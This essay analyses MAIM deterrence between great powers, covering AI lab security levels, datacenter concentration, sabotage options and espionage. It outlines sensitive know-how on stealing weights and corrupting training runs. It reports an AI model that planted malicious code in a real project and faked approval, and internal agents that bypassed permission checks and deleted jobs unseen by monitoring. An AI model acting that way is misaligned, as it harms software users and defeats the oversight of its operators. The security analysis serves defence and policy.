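# Security and the number of datacenters as conditions for mutual AI deterrence

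## How the threat of sabotage is meant to deter a race to superintelligence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime for great powers, in which a state that tries to gain dominance through artificial intelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in March 2025 in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. The name MAIM plays on Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which any attacker can expect to be destroyed in return.

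The threat of sabotage can deter a race to superintelligence only if the sabotage would work. A rival must be able to reach the project through its computers, staff or buildings, and the project must depend on so few sites that hitting them would stop it. The case for MAIM therefore depends on how well AI developers protect themselves against foreign states and how many datacenters the leading models need. Both can change, and people on different sides of the debate want to change them in opposite directions.

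### What a frontier AI project consists of

A frontier AI project, which builds the most advanced models, needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware. The specialised chips that do the arithmetic sit in a datacenter, which connects and cools them and draws electricity from the grid or a nearby power plant. During a training run, which can last for months, the chips process a huge body of data and gradually adjust the numbers inside the model, called the model weights. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model if they have enough chips.

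The rest of the project is knowledge. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training succeed or make it cheaper, are in code, documents, and the heads of researchers and engineers.

Attacks on the chips, the weights and the training run have different effects. Bombing a datacenter destroys chips, but the weights survive if the developer keeps a copy elsewhere. Copying the weights erases the developer's lead but takes nothing else. Corrupting a training run sets the developer back to the last good saved copy, provided somebody notices the damage.

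*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the original paper, argues that states can exploit weaknesses in nearly everything an AI project depends on. Datacenters are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most labs is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that powerful states could block them for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer would rather spend on the race.

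### Why a rival's superintelligence would alarm a state

A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers might develop new weapons faster than other states could counter them. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defences, drones and destructive cyberweapons, but they put more weight on the general speed of invention than on any particular weapon. In the worst case, the leader could neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. A promise to use the AI peacefully would not help much, since Russia, for example, would have no reason to believe such a promise from the United States.

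The argument relies on intelligence recursion to explain how a small lead could become a large one. In intelligence recursion, AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers, and each generation builds the next. A developer a few months ahead could then get much further ahead of everyone else. Humans would also have little chance to check what the systems are building, so the developer might lose control of the result, which would endanger its allies too. Rivals therefore have reason for alarm whether or not the developer keeps control.

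Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present this deterrence partly as a description of the current situation, which requires no treaty. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, spying on foreign AI work and preparing attacks on foreign datacenters are ordinary duties of intelligence agencies and cyber commands, which need little justification to do either. The original paper also recommends making the standoff more stable than it would be by default. Critics say it blurs the description with the recommendation. The distinction matters because a state might well sabotage its rivals without creating a stable balance.

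Some critics doubt the fear behind the threat of sabotage, which is that one side could gain a decisive lead in AI. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), observed that China was then only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models, so a decisive gap might not open. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that there is no single moment when one side could seize control. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a gap of months means little once recursion starts. Better information about datacenters will not settle this disagreement, because it is about how AI will develop.

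In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney splits the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He puts the chance that China expects a near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops artificial superintelligence (ASI) at about 70%. Given that expectation, he estimates a 60% chance that China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The combined probability is roughly 25%. Delaney acknowledges that these figures are his own guesses, but they show where the argument is uncertain, since two of the three steps depend on whether sabotage would do real damage.

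### The ladder of maiming attacks

Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Denial discourages an action by making it likely to fail. Punishment threatens a penalty that would leave the offender worse off even if the action succeeded. *Refining MAIM* (April 2025), a critical essay by David Abecassis in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series, gives arming a threatened ally as an example of denial and economic sanctions as an example of punishment. MAIM relies mostly on denial, since the threat is that sabotage will keep the project from being finished.

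The threatened sabotage consists of maiming attacks, which are any actions meant to disable or set back a rival's AI project. The original paper orders them from covert and narrow to overt and broad. Espionage comes first, since a state has to know which project to attack and where.

The bottom rung is covert sabotage, in which hackers or recruited insiders interfere with a training run to make the model worse, ideally without anyone suspecting an attack. Abecassis doubts that this would achieve much, because developers monitor a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy. Delaney thinks sabotage could also make the United States afraid to rely on a model for military work, if China planted malicious code in the training run or merely claimed that it had.

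The next step is an open cyberattack, for example on a datacenter's cooling or the power plant that supplies it. Software can destroy machinery, as the Stuxnet worm did to centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. But according to Abecassis, Stuxnet likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. He expects a cyberattack on datacenters to cause a slowdown at most, because AI chips vary in make and belong to different operators, who can switch off the power if they see an attack spreading.

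Physical strikes on datacenters with missiles, drones or other conventional weapons rank above cyberattacks on the escalation ladder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the MAIM proposal treats these strikes as a last resort. The top rung is broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI, which deter by punishment rather than denial. Delaney's list includes grimmer steps, such as the assassination of leading researchers and a nuclear detonation high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the country. He thinks the steps become much less likely as they become more severe.

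An escalation ladder has two advantages over a single large threat. The target gets a chance to back down at each rung, and the attacker, who cannot be sure what will work, finds out whether a smaller attack is enough. It is less clear what happens if neither side backs down. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both but deterred neither. He had not yet seen a scenario in which espionage, cyberattack or even physical strikes halted AI development. He calls the sample limited, and the outcome of such games depends heavily on what their designers assume about sabotage.

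### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Wildeford and Delaney name seven features that make nuclear deterrence work: a clear red line, attacks that the victim can see coming, certainty about who launched them, forces that survive a first strike, retaliation that is almost certain to get through, weapons that stay under their owners' control, and a shared understanding of all this. They judge that AI deterrence lacks the first three and the last, and they mark the others as uncertain.

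Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this criticism wrongly judges MAIM by the standards of MAD. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to preempt, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A state that sabotages a project because it looks dangerous does not need forces that can survive a first strike. It also matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur, since the prospect of sabotage by anyone discourages the project. The reply seems right on these points, but it does not address whether rival projects are visible enough to target or whether attacks on them would be reliable. If anything, preemption requires more visibility and reliability than retaliation does.

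The mathematics of the nuclear case shows why reliability matters so much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, considers a state that is thinking about a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D the damage the attacker suffers if it fails, and I the cost of acting. If the attacker can survive by waiting, and the model counts waiting as zero, a strike pays only when the prize exceeds

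$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize that would justify an attack is 102 if the chance of disarming the rival, π, is one in two, and 910 if it is one in ten. Forces that can survive a first strike push π towards zero, so this threshold grows without limit. The paper argues that a race to human-level AI has no such restraint. The follower ends up dominated if the leader keeps its AI under control, and both are ruined if it does not, so waiting is no longer safe.

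MAIM is meant to deter the race by making it likely to fail. The same formula gives a rough idea of how likely failure must be. Here π is the chance that a project survives sabotage, and D is zero because pure denial adds no punishment. The threshold becomes I/π, so a project with a one-in-ten chance of surviving is still worth starting if the prize is more than ten times the cost. A state that believes the prize is lasting dominance will value it far above that. The calculation assumes that a state cares only about the average outcome. Abecassis acknowledges that real leaders often avoid a gamble with a large and probable loss even when the average favours it, which helps MAIM, but he also thinks that fear of a rival's victory could push them to take it.

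Several objections would hold even if security were weak and datacenters were few. Progress towards recursion is gradual, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack, and nobody has said exactly how many steps are too many. A government may be unwilling to strike, since today's norms treat AI training as legitimate business and missile attacks on datacenters as unacceptable. It may also fear escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Delaney adds that the United States seemingly could not tell a conventional Chinese long-range missile from a nuclear one in flight. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is attacked, so it has little reason to halt. Hendrycks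 and Khoja answer that vague red lines deter well enough elsewhere, since no rival has brought down the American power grid to test where the line is. They also say that norms will follow once governments understand the stakes, and that the danger of escalation comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Against RAND, they argue that even a state that races regardless must divert resources into protecting itself, may choose less dangerous methods than recursion, and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This reply partly concedes RAND's point, because it defends sabotage as a way to slow and steer a determined rival, though they also say they do not believe any state would press on at all costs.

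### Which conditions for deterrence depend on security and the number of sites

Abecassis draws on the general literature on deterrence for a checklist of seven conditions. In plain words:

1. A state cannot get the forbidden result without crossing the red line.
2. Its rival can detect a crossing.
3. The rival can make clear where the line runs.
4. The rival is believably able to carry out its threat.
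5. The rival is believably willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the net gain the state could hope for.
7. The state's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

Detection, ability and the weight of the threat depend directly on how well AI projects protect themselves and on how many sites they use.

Large datacenters are hard to hide, and a rival can monitor them more easily when there are fewer of them, but the buildings reveal little about what runs inside. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips, computing power and datacenters are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can substitute for more hardware. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state could mistake a rival's purchase of chips for an ordinary cloud service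 for a threat and launch a needless attack, or it could miss a new method and lose everything. To detect a recursion under way, a rival probably needs access to a lab's internal systems or to somebody who works there, and good security would block that access.

Weak security could also resolve a circularity that Abecassis finds in the proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state cannot credibly threaten to enforce a red line it cannot monitor, and it cannot monitor the line without inspections. While security is weak, spies may be able to gather the evidence that inspectors cannot yet collect, so MAIM might start without anyone's consent.

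A country's ability to sabotage a rival's AI projects covertly depends mainly on the rival's security, because the saboteur needs access. Missile strikes do not require access, but the targets must be few enough to hit. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If those are the right targets, neither country could escalate from covert sabotage to an effective conventional strike.

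The number of sites also determines how much a successful attack sets a project back. If the project depends on one or two datacenters, losing them may end it, or at least halt it until they are rebuilt. If the developer can move the work elsewhere, or spread one training run over several sites, the same attack only delays the project. Abecassis thinks delay is the realistic result, and that a state which believes it can achieve world dominance will not give up because of a delay. To deter such a state, the threatening state would also have to threaten punishment, which he considers far more dangerous than denial.

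Security also affects whether a government is willing to carry out sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if projects came to resist cyberattack and other forms of sabotage, the threat would rest on missiles alone, and the result would be dangerously unstable. Better security against the mildest forms of sabotage forces a government to start with a more drastic one, and a government that would readily approve a hidden intrusion may never approve an air strike.

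### The claim about present conditions

The most direct statement of how MAIM depends on the two conditions is in a reader's comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article. The comment is not part of the essay Hendrycks and Khoja published in September 2025, though it is easy to mistake for it. The commenter defends the MAIM paper but agrees with its critics that limited visibility into rival projects and uncertainty about whether attacks would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter argues that these are not yet problems under "terrible security and few frontier datacenters", but that they eventually will be and states will have to deal with them.

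Here, a frontier datacenter is a site with enough AI chips to carry out a substantial part of the training of a leading model. The commenter would like states to remain vulnerable to one another as the technology changes, for instance by agreeing to keep computing power concentrated and to leave it without certain defences. Mazarr instead wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could hope to gain from a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

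Mazarr's "hundreds" and the comment's "few" could both be right, because Mazarr counts AI-related targets in general and the comment counts only the sites that matter most for training leading models. Whether a rival could stop a project by hitting those few sites depends on how much of their work the others could take over.

The two camps are closer on security. Hendrycks and Khoja call it remarkably lax at most labs, and Arnold, a critic of MAIM in its present form, largely agrees about Western ones. But he doubts that Chinese labs are as vulnerable. Leading Chinese firms have close ties to their government, which operates under far fewer restrictions on domestic counterintelligence, and he thinks their labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones. Chinese firms also publish many of their models, which gives outsiders some view of their work. But if Arnold is right about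 the labs, the United States would find it harder than China to carry out the covert sabotage on which the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder depend, and the vulnerability would be less mutual than the regime's name implies.

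## How well frontier AI companies are protected against states

Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI labs remarkably lax, but a lab that could not keep out a foreign intelligence service might still stop a criminal gang. The usual measure of this difference is the five-level scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published after interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each level is the security a company needs to protect its model weights from a certain kind of attacker.

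| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; regular software updates; limits on who can open sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; physical security keys; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive access; two independent layers of security |
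| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; encryption of the weights even while chips are using them; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; software and hardware made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers; eight independent layers |

SL4 is the first security level meant to withstand attacks by leading cyber powers. At SL3, a company has to assume that some attackers have unexpected access, perhaps because they work there or because they know of a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker has not yet discovered. At SL4, it must also stop trusting ordinary hardware and software at critical points, which slows everyone's work. The leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but they make their greatest effort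 against only a handful of targets. A state that expected to be subjugated through a rival's AI project would surely make that project one of those targets, so SL5, the level meant to withstand such an effort, is probably the one that matters most for mutual sabotage.

RAND counts 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Attackers can run unauthorised code, steal passwords, undermine the system that checks passwords, or find a less protected copy of the weights outside that system. They can also exploit weaknesses peculiar to AI software, eavesdrop on equipment, enter the building, tamper with supplies, or recruit and blackmail staff. The cheapest tools include a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer, and the most drastic method is a military takeover. Eight of the 38 are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A defender has to cover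 all 38, because even excellent software security can't stop an engineer from taking a bribe.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible". Off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so reaching SL5 would require developing much of the equipment. Companies also sell access to their models online, which is hard to do from an isolated network. Some of the changes, such as rethinking how datacenters are built, might take years, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, director of the AI research nonprofit Palisade Research, said that according to RAND's shorter interim report, some of the research could take as long as five years.

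RAND's upper security levels are based more on informed opinion than on measurement. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. But some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

RAND's scale also covers only theft and leaves out attacks that corrupt a model or shut it down, which is an important limitation for MAIM. Several of the strongest measures work because weights fill terabytes of storage, so a company can make moving them out of the building slow and conspicuous. A saboteur needs only to get a few instructions in to corrupt a training run or switch off the cooling. A company's security level may therefore overstate how well it could resist a maiming attack.

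### Where the leading companies stand

Ladish, who had earlier worked on security at the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that works out how AI companies could reach the top level. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, she estimated that most labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the frontier companies at broadly SL3. These estimates are not audits, but together they suggest that the companies advanced by at most one level in about two years, and none of them suggests that the companies can keep out a determined state.

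Anthropic says in its February 2026 risk report that it protects the weights of its stronger models against most non-state attackers, such as cybercriminals and corporate spies. It lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, a second employee's approval for access to weights, and hourly logins for privileged accounts. But the claim explicitly excludes state programmes that target the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic says that stopping these attackers would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

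The exclusions were still there six months later. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company says that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. It expects stopping them to get harder, because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or imitate its models through ordinary accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed them from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell which controls are weak.

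Other companies have published less. *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds some evidence that OpenAI is taking similar steps. In its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises extra security during development for models that reach its highest risk category, "Critical", even if it never releases them. The essay criticizes OpenAI for not specifying what the extra measures would be or when they would start. This matters because a rival would most want to reach the unreleased models, which are usually the strongest and the most closely connected to AI research. The essay credits Anthropic with one measure that RAND places at SL4, allowing only approved software to run on employees' devices. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data only partly meet SL4, because the company enforces them in the network and SL4 requires them in hardware.

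Company promises have also become more conditional. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. This is understandable, because a company that accepts slow and expensive security may fall behind those that do not. But it also means the leading companies may not reach state-proof security, even if they agree that it would be good to have.

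### What is known about Chinese developers

MAIM requires both sides to be vulnerable, and there is much less evidence about China. Ladish and Thiergart based their estimates on experience in or with American companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies' policies and lists the protection of weights as a common element. The twelve include South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. Outsiders know which attackers some American companies are trying to stop, but mostly lack even that information about DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors.

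Arnold argues that Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate because of the Chinese state's counterintelligence powers. This is plausible, but does not establish how well any particular lab protects its computers. American agencies have the means to try to break in. RAND cites press reports that they carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone and planned to place millions of hidden devices and programs in foreign systems. It also reports that the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. These figures indicate the scale of each country's efforts, but not whether an attack on a well-guarded AI project would succeed.

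Because Chinese AI is so open, there is less to gain from stealing model weights, but Chinese companies' unreleased models, methods and training runs remain worth attacking. Thiergart argues that if China catches up with the United States, the threat of sabotage becomes the main reason to care about security. Near the point where AI systems automate AI research, a delay of days, weeks or months might put a country behind for good, and nobody knows how short a delay would be enough. Thiergart's concern was American labs, but the same reasoning applies to Chinese ones.

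### Recorded intrusions, leaks and thefts

AI companies and their suppliers have had many publicly known security failures, most of which took little skill to exploit. In 2022 a loose hacking group called Lapsus$ stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The group also stole source code from Microsoft. Ladish points out that it got into Nvidia by tricking people and needed no zero-days.

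RAND reports that the weights of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, leaked and could not be recalled. It cites news reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and, in January 2024, a model by the French company Mistral that came close to the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4. These are the clearest examples of outsiders getting complete weights.

Also in 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. OpenAI did not report the breach to the authorities because it judged that the hacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich discuss the case in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and note that most AI companies have no duty to report incidents. OpenAI may well have been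 right, but a company is not in the best position to rule out a foreign intelligence service on its own.

A Chinese engineer at Google, which has a strong reputation for security, took more than 500 documents on chip design. The case became public in 2024. It was a theft of know-how by an insider, the kind of attack that falls under Anthropic's exclusions.

Anthropic had several security failures within weeks in 2026. In March, a misconfigured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, before the company meant to announce it. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April, it learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a company's models. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133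 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of the tip. The contractors did not enter the core networks or take customer data or model weights, so they could not keep running the model after losing access.

A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in, by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model on them. RAND includes this method, called distillation, among its 38 routes because it can reproduce much of the weights' value. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* that in September 2026 Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese labs it accuses of copying its models.

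None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights by a state, but that is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public, and most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone finds them. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets, though this was a guess.

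### Weak points in datacenters

A company with good software security can still depend on buildings that other people own, build or maintain. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026), Sara Shah, a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Tal Feldman report that more than 90 percent of public datacenters rent space to several companies at once. An American developer's servers could be one rack away from those of a Chinese firm that must cooperate with Beijing's intelligence services. Short-term contractors constantly swap equipment, and one of them could plant a listening device or install an altered part.

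However, those shared buildings hold only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The largest training runs tend to happen at big sites built for one customer, so I expect this weakness to matter more for the copies of finished models that companies run around the world to serve users.

A thief needs only one of those copies, but a saboteur would gain much less from access to one because damaging it does not affect the training run.

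Datacenters abroad are harder to supervise. Shah and Feldman describe American and Chinese companies competing for the same scarce space in Southeast Asia, where US regulators have no jurisdiction. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich expect energy shortages and slow permits to push many more datacenters outside the West. They also warn that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before it is installed, and some of these components come from China. Spies can also use side-channel attacks, which measure a chip's electricity use or radio emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. Chipmakers keep their designs private, so independent researchers have trouble checking how vulnerable the chips are.

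Common security standards offer limited help because they were written for ordinary datacenters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. These standards do not define model weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical assets. They also focus on traffic entering and leaving a building, whereas the chips in a training cluster mostly exchange data with one another, at volumes that ordinary inspection tools cannot handle.

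Abecassis argues that a developer can undo sabotage by returning to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. This works only if the checkpoint is sound. An attacker who could alter the checkpoints might spoil the recovery as well as the training run, and the foundation finds that existing standards do too little to protect them. It is also concerned about the management network, which operators use to control machines and update their built-in software, because an intruder there could spread damage across a whole cluster.

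American rules have not made up for the companies' weak security. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify who uses their servers to train AI, and a January 2025 rule set conditions for storing model weights. Shah and Feldman consider both effectively dead. In early 2026 the Trump administration also shelved a planned restriction on Chinese equipment in US datacenters, to avoid antagonising Beijing.

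### Plans for stronger protection

The most detailed plan for keeping states out comes from the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is a first draft of the requirements. It plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, and a budget of up to $1 billion. Unlike RAND's scale, the draft covers sabotage as well as theft. It is meant mainly for a lab close to automating AI research, which is the project that MAIM is supposed to deter.

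Under the draft, a company would do its development and training on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the machines that handle the weights would sit in separate enclaves, where only tested and signed code could run. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights in even if every other defence failed. Each enclave would have to fit within one facility, and staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. If so, a developer that protected itself very well against spies could become more dependent on a single building, which would make it easier to stop with a missile.

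Several parts of the plan rely on things that do not exist yet. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and new hardware features take years to develop. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. It is unclear whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Thiergart explained in a 2025 talk that companies cannot simply copy the government's methods because many of their technical staff are foreign citizens, security clearances take too long, and strictly limiting who can see what information would slow research.

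Compartments may be unavoidable for algorithmic secrets, though. A spy can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so limiting outgoing data does little to protect them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to such secrets. It identifies 44 attack routes and mainly recommends dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the framework's two highest levels, this could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Few AI researchers seem likely to accept these measures without strong pressure from their employer or government.

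The bigger problem is that protection against states may come after AI systems have automated AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, thinks this order is likely on the default path, with research automated before anyone reaches SL5. Anthropic writes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. By July 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements to broadly harden its own systems, but it does not promise that these will stop states.

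Anthropic's work on isolated networks has competed with more urgent tasks. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its earlier targets, records that the company postponed the first phase from May to September 2026 to free people for the broader hardening. In May, the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but had put little effort into the matching physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. This is real progress, but still far from moving all of a company's research onto an isolated network.

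Governments have mostly contributed proposals so far. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, one of the RAND report's authors, calls for a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, so that the United States could protect its AI from the most capable states if it chose to. The US standards agency NIST is working on additions to its existing security rules for AI systems. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* found no sign that the US government would compel companies to do more.

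### AI systems as attackers and defenders

RAND defines its security levels by what attackers can do, so a company that changes nothing becomes less secure as attackers improve, and AI is improving them quickly. In May 2025, Thiergart treated it as a milestone that somebody had used an OpenAI model to find a single zero-day in the Linux operating system. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* cited Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as evidence that models were rapidly getting better at hacking on their own, and the UK government's AI Security Institute corroborated this. The essay cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. It also reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, which leaves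 companies very little time to install a fix.

Results on benchmark tasks may not carry over to an AI company's well-defended network, where staff would watch for intruders and attackers would have to go unnoticed long enough to find the weights or the training run. Still, the trend makes it riskier for a company to rely on skilled hackers being scarce. A state can now use software for work that once needed a team of specialists, and assign its people to tasks that still need them, such as recruiting an insider.

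Models have also attacked real targets. The blog post on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that in July 2026 the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access. In ten runs, the models acted against real targets on their own initiative. Anthropic's Mythos 5 hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, submitted it to a public software project, and used a second account to fake approval, though nobody had asked it to attack that project. RAND lists tampering with software that others rely on as one of the routes into an AI company.

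States already use these tools. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, including cases tied to China, Russia and Iran. Anthropic thinks the larger danger is that AI helps at every stage of an intrusion, not only in finding new software flaws, so attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer people.

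Agents working inside AI companies' own networks are also a security risk. The same blog post says that an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started others with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but cannot be sure, because its monitoring did not cover the agents and staff noticed only when the jobs disappeared. A foreign service that took control of such an agent could have done the same damage on purpose. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing permission checks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reports that the company has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

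Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in critical software. By January 2027, Anthropic also aims to have AI investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human involvement, and to keep central records of its important development work that AI can search for signs of spies, intruders and misbehaving models. These searches could help a great deal against covert sabotage, which relies on small changes going unnoticed.

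A company still has to fix the flaws it finds, however. An AI company can repair its own code quickly, but it also runs software from many suppliers and has to wait for their fixes. Its main advantage is that it can use its newest model to look for flaws in its own network before any rival has a model as good. That advantage would end sooner if the model were stolen.

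## What a rival can see, steal and damage when security is weak

An intelligence service that gets into a frontier AI company can watch the work, copy the model or corrupt the training. The same intrusion might allow all three. But victims notice damage more readily than spying, so a state that sabotages a project risks losing its ability to watch it.

### What a spy needs to find out

A state that wants to threaten an AI project has to know that it exists, how close it is to a dangerous capability, and which machines it runs on. Outsiders can find large datacenters from satellite images, building permits, and purchases of chips and electricity, but these reveal little about the work inside.

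Access to the company's systems would fill most of these gaps. The software that assigns jobs to chips records what is running, where, and on how much of the company's hardware. Internal test results show how good the unreleased models are. Plans, code and staff messages would show how much research AI systems already do without people, which is the best evidence of an intelligence recursion. A few documents might be enough to show this.

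Even a spy with full access could not be sure how capable a rival's next model will be. In his MIRI essay, Abecassis points out that the developers themselves cannot predict how good it will be at, for example, finding software flaws. A model can also improve considerably after its main training, through further training and better tools. A company's plans don't necessarily reveal a dangerous aim either, because a company that only wants an AI that is better at programming may get one that is better at AI research as well. A spy who reads staff messages learns only what the staff expect, which may be wrong.

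Delaney thinks China would probably be able to follow the technical work in American projects, since its intelligence services are capable and American security is unlikely to keep them out. He is less sure that China would draw the right conclusions. Influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, Beijing could have accurate reports about an American project and still see no reason to stop it.

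The reports also have to arrive in time. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence in most projections, but Abecassis finds it plausible that one could happen too fast for any response. If a recursion took three months, and the rival needed one month to confirm it and another to decide what to do, it would have one month left to carry out an attack that works. An intelligence service with live access to the company's systems might confirm a recursion within days, but one that relies on an agent who reports every few weeks could easily be too late.

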